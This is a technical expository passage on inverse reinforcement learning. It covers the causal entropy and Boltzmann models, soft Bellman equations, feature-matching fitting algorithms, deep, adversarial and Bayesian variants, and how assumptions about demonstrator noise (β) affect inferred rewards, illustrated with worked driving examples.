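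*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced the 2008 treatment with one that accounts for the order in which the driver learns things. Her choice of road can depend on what has happened so far, but not on the barrier's position, which she discovers later. The new method therefore maximises the *causal entropy*, the sum of the entropies of the actions, each given only the states and actions up to that point. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), applied the same principle to drivers, pedestrians and players of games.

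In the resulting *causal entropy model* (MCE), the demonstrator follows the policy that maximises the expected total of her rewards plus 1/β times the entropy of her choice at each step. We can find this policy by working backwards from the destination. At the last junction, she faces a single choice of the kind that Ortega and Braun analysed, with a uniform default, so her probabilities are exponential in reward. The highest total of reward and entropy that she can achieve there is (1/β) log Σ exp(β × reward). This number becomes the value of reaching the junction, and we use it to solve the junction before. Repeating the step gives the *soft Bellman equations*:

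Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β × Q_soft(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(β × (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)))

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for a trip that ends. The ordinary Bellman equations, which define the optimal Q-values, take the maximum over actions where the second line has the logarithm. The logarithm acts as a soft maximum, which is at least as high as the best option. For the driver's three roads to work, with rewards of −10, −11 and −13, the maximum is −10 and the soft maximum is −9.65.

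Chance appears only in the first equation, which takes a plain average over the possible outcomes. The crossing road's soft Q-value is ½ × 3 + ½ × (−3) = 0 and the safe road's is 1, so the driver takes the crossing road about 27% of the time. At β = 3 this falls to 5%, as it should for a driver who chooses more carefully.

Maximising the entropy of complete trajectories would bring back part of the bias. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy is the sum of the causal entropy and the entropy of the chance events, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. The barrier adds log 2, or 0.69, of entropy to the crossing road. Even if the barrier's odds were fixed at their true values, this bonus would raise the probability of taking that road from 27% to 42%.

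In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues also prove a guarantee about prediction that the 2008 approach lacks. Suppose an observer predicts each action from what has happened so far, and receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave the action taken. Among predictors that know only the demonstrator's average feature counts and the odds of the chance events, the causal entropy model has the smallest worst-case penalty.

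They tested the model on a simulated helicopter that was supposed to hover. To produce the demonstrations, they added noise to an optimal controller's actions and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. They then inferred a cost function from these flights and built the best controller for it. Under the true costs, this controller did at least as well as the demonstrations. A controller based on an older method, which looks for a cost function that makes the flights optimal, did poorly. The test shows that the new method can handle random noise in an optimal controller's actions, but it provides little evidence about human pilots. The test also left out the 2008 approximation, so the results don't show how much the new treatment of uncertain outcomes helped.

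### Why a worse action can be more likely

The causal entropy model also has an oddity. Suppose turn A leads to a single route with a reward of −1, and turn B leads to another junction with five routes, each with a reward of −2. Every trip through B takes a minute longer than the trip through A.

The action-level model compares the best route after each turn. The optimal Q-values are −1 for A and −2 for B, so the driver takes A about 73% of the time. In the causal entropy model, the soft value of the junction after B is −2 + log 5, or −0.39, which is higher than −1. She therefore takes B about 65% of the time, even though it is the worse turn. The route through A is the most likely route, at 35%, compared with 13% for each of the five routes through B.

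An observer who assumes the wrong one of these models will misjudge the routes. If the driver follows the action-level model and takes A 73% of the time, an observer who assumes the causal entropy model will conclude that A is better by 2.6 minutes, when the real difference is one minute. The extra 1.6 minutes is log 5, the amount needed to cancel the causal entropy model's bonus for having five routes.

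Skalse and Abate suggest that the entropy bonus roughly captures how people with limited abilities avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes. They describe a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes, where missing a connection would make the journey longer. An optimal agent would choose the faster route, but someone who makes mistakes may prefer the direct train.

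The causal entropy model reproduces this preference only in some versions of the example. Suppose the route with a change takes 30 minutes if the traveller walks briskly and 50 if she dawdles, while the direct train takes 30.5 minutes at either pace. The action-level model gives the direct train a probability of 38%. The causal entropy model gives it 55%, because both paces are equally good there, which adds a bonus of log 2 to the train's value. If the observer doesn't list the two paces as separate actions for the direct train, the bonus disappears and the probability returns to 38%. The risk of missing the connection never lowers the value of the route with a change, because a soft maximum can't be lower than the best option. The model assigns higher values to situations with many acceptable actions, and whether this amounts to avoiding mistakes depends on which actions the observer lists.

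### The same model in economics

The economist John Rust had arrived at the same equations in 1987, in a study of how the maintenance superintendent of a bus company decided when to replace engines. Rust's *dynamic discrete choice* model extends random utility to a series of decisions. At each decision, the model adds a new random error to the value of every action, which the agent sees but the observer doesn't. The agent takes the action with the highest total, knowing that there will be new errors at every later decision.

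If the errors are independent Gumbel variables, the choice probabilities are exponential, for the same reason as in a single choice. To plan ahead, the agent also needs to know how good it is to reach a state before seeing its errors, which is the average of the highest total available there. Let v_a be the value of action a without its error. The probability that every total is below x is the product of the separate probabilities:

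Π_a exp(−exp(−β(x − v_a))) = exp(−exp(−βx) × Σ_a exp(βv_a))

The right-hand side is again a Gumbel distribution, shifted upwards by (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βv_a). If the errors average zero, the highest total averages exactly this amount. This average is the soft value of the state, so the agent's planning problem leads to the soft Bellman equations, and the two models give identical choice probabilities. The argument requires that new errors are drawn at each decision, independently of earlier ones, and that they affect the next state only through the action taken.

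In Rust's model, the bonus for having more routes arises because the largest of five errors is on average log 5, or 1.6 minutes, better than a single error. If the errors stand for real advantages that the driver notices at the junction, such as a gap in the traffic, turn B lets her choose the best of five routes. Her trips through B are then better on average than her trips through A, at −0.39 against −1. In that case she is right to take B more often, and the observer was wrong to call it the worse turn.

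The bonus makes less sense if the errors are misjudgements. Each of the five routes takes her two minutes, so she gains nothing from having more of them. The causal entropy model would describe her correctly only if she counted her future mistakes as benefits. The action-level model is no more realistic, because it assumes that she ignores her future errors. A driver who expected to make mistakes and allowed for the delays they cause would fit neither model.

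### When the versions agree

| | Three equally good paths | Probability of the level crossing | Probability of B, with five worse routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-level model, with the 2008 treatment of luck | One third each | 79% | 65% |
| Action-level model | 50%, 25%, 25% | 27% | 27% |
| Causal entropy model | One third each | 27% | 65% |

The path-level and causal entropy models give the same probabilities when each action has only one possible result and the starting state is known. Gleave and Toyer prove this by multiplying the action probabilities along a path. Without discounting, each step contributes a factor of exp(β × (r + V_soft(next state) − V_soft(current state))). The value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The product is therefore exp(β × total reward) divided by exp(β × V_soft(start)), which is the path-level formula with the denominator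 as its partition function. With a discount factor below 1, the identity holds only for an adjusted likelihood that gives later actions less weight and is no longer a proper probability distribution.

The action-level and causal entropy models agree when no choices remain after the current one, so they give the same result for the level crossing. They also agree when every available action leads to the same bonus for later choices. A grid of streets with equally many good routes in every direction would nearly meet this second condition.

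A higher β reduces most of the remaining differences, because the bonus for extra routes is divided by β. In the example with five worse routes, A becomes the more likely turn in the causal entropy model once β exceeds 1.6, and at β = 10 both models choose it almost every time. Exact ties are an exception, so the three equally good paths keep their different probabilities at every positive β. The 2008 treatment of luck is another exception, since its optimism grows with β.

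Completely random behaviour also differs between the models. At β = 0, the action-level driver chooses each turn with equal probability, so she takes B half the time. The path-level driver chooses each route with equal probability and takes B five times out of six, as does the causal entropy driver in the limit as β approaches 0.

### Which version researchers use

Researchers still use all three. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer called causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL. In November 2024 Skalse and Abate wrote that most IRL algorithms assume either optimal behaviour, the action-level model or the causal entropy model. Some newer work uses none of the exponential versions. For example, the 2026 method of Kim and colleagues assumes only a limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum.

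Methods for large problems often still use the path-level formula. Gleave and Toyer describe two that learn rewards with neural networks for tasks such as controlling simulated robots. Guided Cost Learning is based on the path-level model. Adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from an imitator's, can be derived from causal entropy, but many of its main results hold only if the outcome of each action is certain. That assumption holds in a deterministic simulator but is less reliable for a car in traffic.

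Google's 2023 hybrid method for Maps lies between the action-level and path-level models. It uses exponential choice probabilities for a set number of steps, then assumes the driver follows the best route. With one such step it is the action-level model, and with no limit on the steps it is the path-level model, which on a road map is the same as the causal entropy model.

The three models are easier to tell apart by their equations than by their names, because "maximum entropy" can refer to either the path-level or the causal entropy model, and "Boltzmann-rational" can refer to any of the three. A maximum in the value of later states indicates the action-level model, while a logarithm of summed exponentials indicates one of the other two. When outcomes are uncertain, the path-level model averages over them after exponentiating the rewards, while the causal entropy model averages before exponentiating.

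## Fitting a reward to demonstrations

Once an observer has chosen a version of the exponential model, they fit a reward by finding the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm takes a map (the states, actions and transition probabilities), the features of each state and a set of recorded trips, and returns one weight per feature. The data determine only the product of β and the reward weights, so the fitted weights include β as a factor.

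### One left turn

Suppose two routes lead from a town to a factory, and they differ only in that one of them includes a left turn. Drivers take the route without the turn 80% of the time. If θ is the weight on a left turn, the path-level model gives the other route a probability of exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)). The average log-likelihood of a recorded trip is then

L(θ) = 0.2 × θ − log(1 + exp(θ))

and its slope is 0.2 − exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)). This is the average number of left turns in the record minus the average number that the model expects.

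At θ = 0 the model gives each route a probability of one half, so the expected number of left turns per trip is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Adding the gradient to the weight lowers θ to −0.3, which reduces the expected count to 0.43 and makes the next gradient −0.23. The steps shrink as the two counts approach each other, and they stop when exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)) = 0.2. The fitted weight is therefore ln(0.25), or about −1.39.

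The calculation has the same form with many features. The log-likelihood is Σ_k θ_k F_k − log Z, where F_k is the recorded average of feature k. The derivative of log Z with respect to θ_k is the model's expected count of that feature, so each component of the gradient is the observed count minus the expected count. Setting the gradient to zero makes the two counts equal for every feature. Ziebart and colleagues imposed this same constraint when they derived the model from maximum entropy, which is why maximising entropy and maximising likelihood lead to the same weights.

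### A backward pass and a forward pass

The observed counts come straight from the record. The expected counts are harder to compute because they average over every possible route, and twenty junctions in a row with two choices at each give more than a million routes. Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes over the map, without listing the routes.

Suppose a driver can get to work by a direct road with one left turn, or can take a road with no left turns to a junction. From the junction, two roads lead to work, one with no left turns and the other with one. The current weight on left turns is −1.

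The backward pass starts at the destination, which has a partition function of 1. At each earlier state, an action contributes exp(reward of the step) times the partition function of the state it leads to, and the state's partition function is the sum of these contributions. The junction gets 1 + exp(−1) = 1.368. Home gets exp(−1) × 1 for the direct road plus 1 × 1.368 for the road to the junction, for a total of 1.736. A state's partition function is the total weight of all routes from there to work, and its logarithm is the soft value from the soft Bellman equations. Dividing an action's contribution by its state's partition function gives the action's probability. The driver takes the direct road from home 21% of the time, and at the junction she takes the road with the left turn 27% of the time.

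The forward pass starts with one driver at home and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected visits to each road and junction. The direct road gets 0.212 visits and the junction gets 0.788, with 0.212 visits going from the junction to the road with the left turn. Both of these routes include one left turn, so the expected number of left turns is 0.212 + 0.212 = 0.424. If the recorded average is 0.2 per trip, the gradient is 0.2 − 0.424 = −0.224. The algorithm adjusts the weight and repeats both passes until the expected number matches the recorded average, which happens at a weight of −2.08. This is lower than −1.39 because two of the three routes now contain a left turn.

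For the twenty junctions in a row, the backward pass adds up 40 contributions instead of going through a million routes. On a map with loops, a trip can take any number of steps, so Ziebart and colleagues run both passes for a large fixed number of steps.

### Why the search has a single peak

On a deterministic map, the log-likelihood has only one peak, so an algorithm that follows the gradient uphill cannot get stuck on a minor one. Raising the weight of a feature moves probability towards routes that contain more of it, so the expected count never falls as the weight rises. Because the observed count stays fixed, the slope of the log-likelihood never increases, which rules out a second peak. The same holds in every direction when there are many weights, because the second derivative is minus the variance of a combination of feature counts, and a variance is never negative. Such a function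 is concave, and maximising it is a *convex* optimisation problem.

More than one set of weights can still maximise the likelihood. If every left turn on the map comes with a traffic light, only the sum of the two weights affects the fit. The likelihood can also have no maximum at any finite weight. If no driver had ever turned left, it would keep rising as the weight on left turns fell towards minus infinity. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method that in effect penalises large weights.

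They claim convexity only for deterministic maps. When actions have uncertain outcomes, averaging the model over the possible outcomes puts a sum inside the logarithm, and the argument about slopes fails. The 2008 approximation restores convexity because it only multiplies each path's exponential by a fixed probability. In the causal entropy model, the soft value of the starting state replaces log Z. Gleave and Toyer fit the weights by alternating between solving the soft Bellman equations and taking a gradient step, where the gradient is again the observed counts minus the expected counts. The soft value is the highest total of expected reward and entropy that any policy achieves. Each policy's total is linear in the weights, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so this problem also has no local maxima below the global one.

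### What matching feature counts guarantees

At the peak, the fitted policy has the same average feature counts as the demonstrators. If their true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the fitted policy earns the same average reward as they do, by Abbeel and Ng's result. This doesn't depend on how the demonstrators choose. In the town with two routes, four in five drivers might never turn left while the rest always do, so that no driver chooses randomly. A policy that turns left on 20% of trips still earns the same average reward as they do.

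The guarantee holds for every possible set of true weights, so it can't be evidence for any particular set. The drivers might like left turns, with a true weight of +1, but mostly avoid this one because they wrongly think the council has banned it. The fitted weight would still be −1.39, which has the wrong sign, but the fitted policy would satisfy the guarantee because it would earn 0.2 per trip, the same as the drivers.

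The guarantee also covers only the fitted policy, including its noise, in the environment where the drivers made their trips. A self-driving car that optimised the fitted reward would never turn left, so it would earn 0 per trip, less than the drivers who supplied the data. If the true weight were −1, the same car would do better than the drivers. The observer can't tell from the guarantee which of these will happen.

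Leaving out a feature breaks the guarantee. The driver with three routes to work took the ring road on 30% of her trips, but the model fitted to her average travel time predicts only 23%. If she takes that route for the bakery, the fitted policy will match her average travel time but visit the bakery less often than she does. Ziebart and colleagues note that the bounds on sampling error grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, so adding features requires fairly little extra data.

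### Computing the sums exactly

Snoswell and colleagues found that the published versions of the two passes compute the expected counts only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. The level crossing shows one way this can happen. Under the 2008 formula, the barrier is up on 99.8% of the trips that use the crossing. But the 2008 forward pass moves drivers using the barrier's real odds, so it sends half of those trips into a closed barrier. The gradient is then wrong, because the counts come from a different distribution from the one whose likelihood the algorithm is supposed to maximise.

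The exact algorithm computes the probability of each step from three factors: the total weight of all partial routes leading up to it, the weight of the step itself, and the total weight of all routes onwards. When trips differ in length, the running time grows with the square of the longest trip's length. Adding a dummy state, where finished trips stay until the longest one ends, makes the time grow only in proportion to that length. This made the program about ten times faster on one small test problem and about a hundred times faster on a larger one.

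Snoswell and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated grid of 16 squares where moves have uncertain outcomes, using 50 demonstrations from an optimal policy. To score a learned reward, they found the best policy for it and added up, over all squares, the difference between that policy's value and the truly best policy's. The exact algorithm's average error was 55, against 634 and 597 for two versions of Ziebart's. The error did not go to zero with more data, because even the optimal policy reached the goal in only about 82% of attempts. It did go to zero when they kept only the successful attempts. That fits the optimism of the path-level formula, which treats bad luck partly as a choice, so that failed attempts count as evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

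The exact method also scaled to the road network of Porto, Portugal, with 292,604 road segments and 13,551 taxi trips for training. Fitting took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation. The exact method predicted routes better than a shortest-path rule, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule. The 2008 algorithm's poor result is hard to reconcile with its success on the Pittsburgh taxis. Ziebart and colleagues had compared each Pittsburgh trip only with reasonably good routes, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

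### Rewards from neural networks

A weighted sum of features can't represent a driver who minds left turns only in heavy traffic, unless someone adds that combination as a feature. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a state's features and returns its reward. The two passes stay the same. The difference between observed and expected visits to each state determines whether the reward there should rise or fall, and backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, converts that difference into changes in the network's parameters. Ziebart's original method is the special case of a network with a single linear output.

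The method uses the exponential assumption to compute the expected visits. Wulfmeier and colleagues state the path-level formula, but their program solves the soft Bellman equations, so it uses the causal entropy model when outcomes are uncertain. Their synthetic demonstrators fit neither model. They took random actions 30% of the time and otherwise followed the optimal policy, and such random actions do not become rarer as they lose more reward. The method still matched the best existing methods on standard benchmarks and beat them on a new benchmark with a more complicated reward.

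The extra flexibility means that the search can have many local maxima. Gleave and Toyer note that the justification by feature matching no longer applies to non-linear rewards, although the method seems to work well in practice. A network flexible enough to give every state its own reward could match how often the demonstrator visits each state, which would guarantee performance equal to the demonstrator's for any reward that depends on the state. With few demonstrations, though, it would also reproduce chance events in the data, such as a detour that one driver took once.

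### Sampling the alternatives

Both passes need a map with a manageable number of states. A robot arm has a continuous range of positions and speeds, and there is often no accurate model of how it will respond to a command. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) keeps the path-level model but estimates the partition function from sampled trajectories. It draws trajectories from a known distribution q and averages exp(reward)/q over them. Dividing by q corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others.

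The driver's three routes show why the choice of q matters. Measured relative to the motorway, their exponentials at β = 1 are 1, 0.368 and 0.050, which sum to 1.418. If the sampler picks each route a third of the time, the draws contribute 3, 1.10 or 0.15, and these average 1.418. If it picks the motorway 98% of the time, about four in five sets of ten draws will contain only motorway trips, and each of those sets will give an estimate of 1.02 instead of 1.418. The ideal sampler follows the exponential model itself, because every draw then contributes 1.418, but this requires already knowing the reward.

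Finn and colleagues therefore improve the sampler and the reward together. The robot performs trajectories with its current controller, the algorithm updates the reward using all the samples so far, and a reinforcement learning step then moves the controller towards trajectories that score higher under the new reward. When batches were small, they also had to include the demonstrations in the samples used to estimate the partition function. Otherwise the algorithm could raise the reward of the demonstrations without limit, because the estimate would not rise to offset it.

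"Guided Cost Learning" applied its method to real robots, including one that learned to place a dish gently in a rack, and reported large improvements over earlier methods. When a few demonstrations are not enough to learn a reward that works in all situations, the paper suggests keeping the learned controller instead. This is sensible if the aim is for the robot to do the task, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the demonstrator values.

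Adversarial IRL trains an imitator to fool a classifier and does not need to estimate a partition function. The classifier's odds that an action came from the demonstrator are exp(score) divided by the imitator's probability of taking it. For the best possible classifier, these odds equal the demonstrator's probability divided by the imitator's, so the score must equal the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. For the drivers who turn left 20% of the time, the two scores are log 0.2 and log 0.8, and their difference is −1.39, the same weight as before. The method makes the exponential assumption when it treats a log probability as a measure of value. In a longer task, the score also reflects where an action leads, which depends on the environment, so the algorithm has to separate this effect from the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse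 Reinforcement Learning*, report that their method recovered rewards that still worked after the environment's dynamics changed, and greatly outperformed earlier methods in such tests.

### Keeping a distribution over rewards

These methods all return a single reward function, whether the record contains ten trips or ten thousand. Bayesian methods instead return a probability distribution over rewards. Suppose the observer has seen ten trips, two of them with the left turn, and initially treats all values of the weight θ as equally plausible. Then θ lies between about −3.5 and −0.1 with 95% probability. After a thousand trips with the same proportion of left turns, the range narrows to between −1.54 and −1.23. These ranges account for the limited number of trips but assume that the exponential model is correct. If the drivers were mistaken about a ban, more trips would narrow the range just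 as quickly around the wrong weight.

Ramachandran and Amir use the action-level model. In larger problems, the resulting distribution over rewards has no simple formula, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, explores the distribution by a random walk. At each step, it proposes a small change to the reward, computes the new Q-values, and accepts or rejects the change based on how well the new reward explains the data and how plausible that reward was beforehand. Computing the Q-values means solving a planning problem, and the walk may need thousands of steps.

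Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and works out the reward from them, which takes only simple arithmetic. The reward of a step is its Q-value minus the discounted average of the best Q-value available afterwards. Without discounting, if turning left is worth −5 in total and the rest of the journey is worth −4, the turn itself costs 1. This shortcut also makes it easy to compute gradients, which allow the walk to take longer steps. The researchers measured the seconds needed per effective sample, a count that allows for the similarity of neighbouring samples, on square grids of three sizes:

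| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, gradients alone made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values gave a further speedup of about 24 times. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching distributions on the smallest grid, as expected.

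In that small grid, the demonstrator headed for a corner square that ended the task and had a true reward of 10. The distribution allowed for positive rewards there but also for mildly negative ones, because someone may hurry to the exit either to collect a prize or to escape unpleasant surroundings. The negative values were plausible only if rewards elsewhere were also negative. A method that returned one number per square would not have shown this connection.

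Bayesian methods are still slow. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, while an approximate method took one to five minutes. But ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach nearly expert performance, and Bajgar and colleagues see it partly as a way to check faster approximations. They also note that the Bayesian approach works with any behavioural model, since a different model only changes the likelihood. The exponential is therefore easier to replace here than in methods whose gradient depends on it.

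### Recent applications and extensions

Recent work still relies on the older fitting methods. *Watch This* (2016) used neural rewards for path planning in cities, and *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) uses them to learn docking from expert data. The docking network combines map features with information about the vessel's motion, and training still maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model.

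*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the causal entropy method to very large populations, in which each agent responds to the population's overall behaviour. It uses the long-run average reward per step instead of the total reward over a trajectory. Among all policies that match the expert's long-run feature averages, it selects the one with the highest causal entropy and recovers the reward from the matching constraint. It justifies this choice by describing the policy as the least biased explanation of the data, which is Jaynes's argument.

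## How noisy the demonstrator is assumed to be

Most researchers choose β by convention. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier work often leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixes it by rule of thumb.

The demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward weights, so the choice of β does not affect predictions if the reward can have any scale. It matters when the scale is fixed, for example by a list of candidate rewards with definite values, a constraint on the size of the weights, or a task where the observer already knows the reward.

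### How one odd trip can decide the matter

Suppose the ring road is closed, so the driver can take only the motorway or the river road, which is three minutes slower. The observer considers two equally plausible candidate reward functions. In one, each minute of driving reduces her reward by 1. In the other, she doesn't care which road she takes. She then takes the motorway nine times and the river road once. The table shows how these trips change the odds that she cares about time.

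| Assumed β | Each motorway trip multiplies the odds by | The river-road trip divides them by | Odds after ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 3 to 1 in favour |
| 1 | 1.91 | 10.5 | 31 to 1 in favour |
| 3 | 2.00 | 4,052 | 8 to 1 against |

At β = 3, the single river-road trip outweighs the nine motorway trips. Each motorway trip can at most double the odds in favour of the time candidate, because the indifferent candidate already gives it a probability of one half. The river-road trip can lower those odds without limit, because its probability under the time candidate falls exponentially as β rises. At β = 0.1, the observer expects nearly random choices from either kind of driver, and so learns little from a record that is quite informative. The evidence for the time candidate is strongest at β = 0.73, where the model predicts nine motorway trips in ten and the odds reach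 about 40 to 1.

More data doesn't correct the mistake. After a hundred trips in the same proportions, an observer who assumes β = 3 would put the odds against the demonstrator caring about time at about a billion to one.

### Measuring the cost of a wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues measured this harm in simulations. An agent moved around a grid of 100 cells in four colours, and the reward consisted of one number per colour. The observer considered 1,000 candidate rewards, each scaled so that the squares of its four numbers added up to one. The observer then received five pieces of feedback from a simulated person, which were all demonstrations, all comparisons (choosing the better of two trajectories) or all emergency stops (choosing when to halt the agent). The observer averaged the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and planned for the average reward. The researchers scored the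 plan by its *regret*, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that it missed.

To estimate β, the researchers first collected five pieces of feedback on each of four rewards that the observer knew. β was then the only unknown, so the observer could search for the value that made the feedback most probable. The estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average.

Planning with the fitted β worked about as well as planning with the true β. An observer who always assumed β = 1 did much worse when the person was noisier than that, but hardly worse when the person was more accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β when no good estimate is available.

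The observer who underestimated β still inferred rewards with a larger squared error than the one who fitted it, even though their plans were about equally good. This error matters mainly to someone who wants to know the reward itself, rather than just find a good route through the same grid.

The paper also claims to prove that if the person is optimal, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. The proof omits the partition function, which differs between rewards, and the claim is false in general. Suppose a driver always takes a road that is one minute faster. At β = 1, the true reward gives each of these choices a probability of 73%, but a candidate reward that triples the penalty for each minute gives them 95% and so fits better. The case for guessing low therefore rests on the simulations and on the asymmetry between ordinary and odd choices.

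### When the errors are not random

In further simulations, the people had systematic biases, modelled as in earlier work by Chan, Critch and Dragan. Myopic people discounted the future too steeply, people with *extremal bias* paid most attention to the most intense moments of an experience, and optimists overestimated the probability of good outcomes. Fitting β to demonstrations reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. When people had both myopia and extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with a fitted β. An observer who knew the exact biases had a regret of 0.05, but with standard errors of around 0.1, this is not clearly better than the result with a fitted β.

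Fitting β can help if a bias makes people look noisier by about the same amount whatever they want. This was roughly true of the myopic demonstrators, whose best-fitting β was similar under different rewards. For optimists, the best β depended on the reward, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks didn't carry over well. At some extreme levels of optimism, no candidate reward reproduced the behaviour closely. Fitting also fell short for extreme myopia, because nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well.

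Some of the benefit probably came from caution alone. When the researchers lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5 for myopic demonstrators, its performance came closer to that of the fitted value. A lower β makes the observer less confident in every conclusion, but it carries no information about which way the bias pushed the person's choices.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people aged 21 to 58, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult on purpose. The agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the participant pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. For each reward, the researchers fitted β using the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations compared with assuming β = 1 (p = 0.02), but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which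 participants answered almost perfectly.

The improvement was clearest when the system could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). A demonstration from an accurate person is very informative because it singles out one trajectory from a huge number, but a noisy person often follows trajectories that reveal little about the reward. In that case, a comparison between two well-chosen trajectories is more useful. A system that overestimates how well people demonstrate may keep asking for demonstrations when comparisons would be more useful.

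All of this evidence comes from 35 trials with seven people, using an interface that made one type of feedback much harder to give. It indicates that large differences in β matter, but not how large the differences usually are. The researchers also told the participants which rewards to aim for. Calibrating β is harder when researchers can't assign the goal, and Ghosal and colleagues do not solve that problem.

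### Why theory finds a wrong β harmless

These experiments seem to conflict with a theorem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that in both the action-level and causal entropy models, a wrong β never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact choice probabilities and finds a reward that reproduces them. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 3, dividing the true reward by three gives the same probabilities and leaves every ranking unchanged.

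The observer in Ghosal and colleagues' grid couldn't divide the reward by three because all the candidate rewards had the same overall size. The two-road example has the same restriction. If the observer who assumed β = 3 had also considered a candidate in which each minute subtracts 1/3 from the reward, that candidate would have beaten indifference by 31 to 1, as the original candidate did at β = 1.

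Fixing the size of the weights can distort their relative values even with unlimited data. Suppose each minute lowers the driver's reward by 0.6 and each left turn lowers it by 0.8, so that the squared weights add up to one, and her β is 1. She takes the faster road 65% of the time when two roads differ only by a minute, and avoids the left turn 69% of the time when they differ only by a turn. With the true weights, an observer who assumes β = 3 would expect 86% and 92%, which is far more consistent than she is.

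If the record contains equally many choices of each kind, the best-fitting weights at β = 3, with their size fixed, are 0.35 for a minute and 0.94 for a left turn. These weights make her choices about minutes look noisier, but they fit her choices about turns less well. The observer concludes that she minds a left turn 2.7 times as much as a minute, when the true ratio is 1.3. An observer who assumes β = 0.3 gets a ratio of about 1.3, which agrees with the finding that low guesses of β do less harm.

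A small sample doesn't cause this problem by itself. If the observer starts out treating all weights as equally plausible, tripling β divides every weight in the resulting distribution by three. But observers usually have some prior belief about how large the weights are, and a belief that favours weights near 1 works like a softer version of the fixed size. Ten trips may be too few to overcome this belief and ten thousand may be enough, whereas no amount of data can overcome a strictly fixed size.

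Assuming the same β for different types of feedback can distort the inferred reward even when its overall scale doesn't matter. Suppose a driver dislikes an extra minute of travel and a left turn equally. In a survey about roads that differ by a minute, she picks the faster one 95% of the time. When she is driving in a hurry, she avoids a left turn 65% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both will infer a penalty of 2.94 for the minute and 0.62 for the turn, so the turn seems only about a fifth as bad as the minute. Rescaling the whole reward can't correct this because it changes both penalties by the same factor. The observer needs to know that the driver's β is almost five times as high in the survey as on the road.

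The theorem also doesn't cover the simulations with biased people. Those people all chose with β = 1 according to their own distorted values, so the default matched their noise level. Fitting β helped by compensating for a different kind of error.

### Different values for different people and places

Using a single β means treating every choice as equally noisy, but some people are more skilled than others. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume all demonstrators share one reward, but each has their own β and a bias that shifts the reward as they perceive it. To fit the shared weights, the method compares each demonstrator's observed and expected feature counts and multiplies the difference by that person's β, so more precise demonstrators have more influence. Ordinary feature matching would perform only as well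 as the average demonstrator.

On simulated grids with five demonstrators, the method performed 30% better on average than maximum entropy IRL, but the demonstrators followed the method's own model of skill and bias, so the test favoured it. Beliaev and Pedarsani also tested the method on two Atari games, combining a trained program's play with recordings of human players. It scored 17% higher than a similar method that treated all the data as coming from one source. The human recordings had different colours and frame timing from the simulated games, so some of the gain may have come from discounting mismatched recordings rather than from recognising skill.

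The shared reward is not unique, even under the method's own assumptions. The method could set it to zero and attribute all behaviour to individual biases, so Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases. Estimates of expertise also depend on how similar people's goals are. If one driver takes a road that is a minute faster 95% of the time and another takes it 60% of the time, the first may be about seven times as precise, or may care roughly seven times as much about saving a minute.

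People may also be noisier in some situations than in others, such as at a confusing junction. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β depend on the state and multiplies each state's reward by its β. The method can't separate β from the reward using one person's behavior, so it needs several people who share a reward but differ in where they make mistakes. Lerner recovered the parameters of simulated agents in a small grid but did not run the planned tests on human data.

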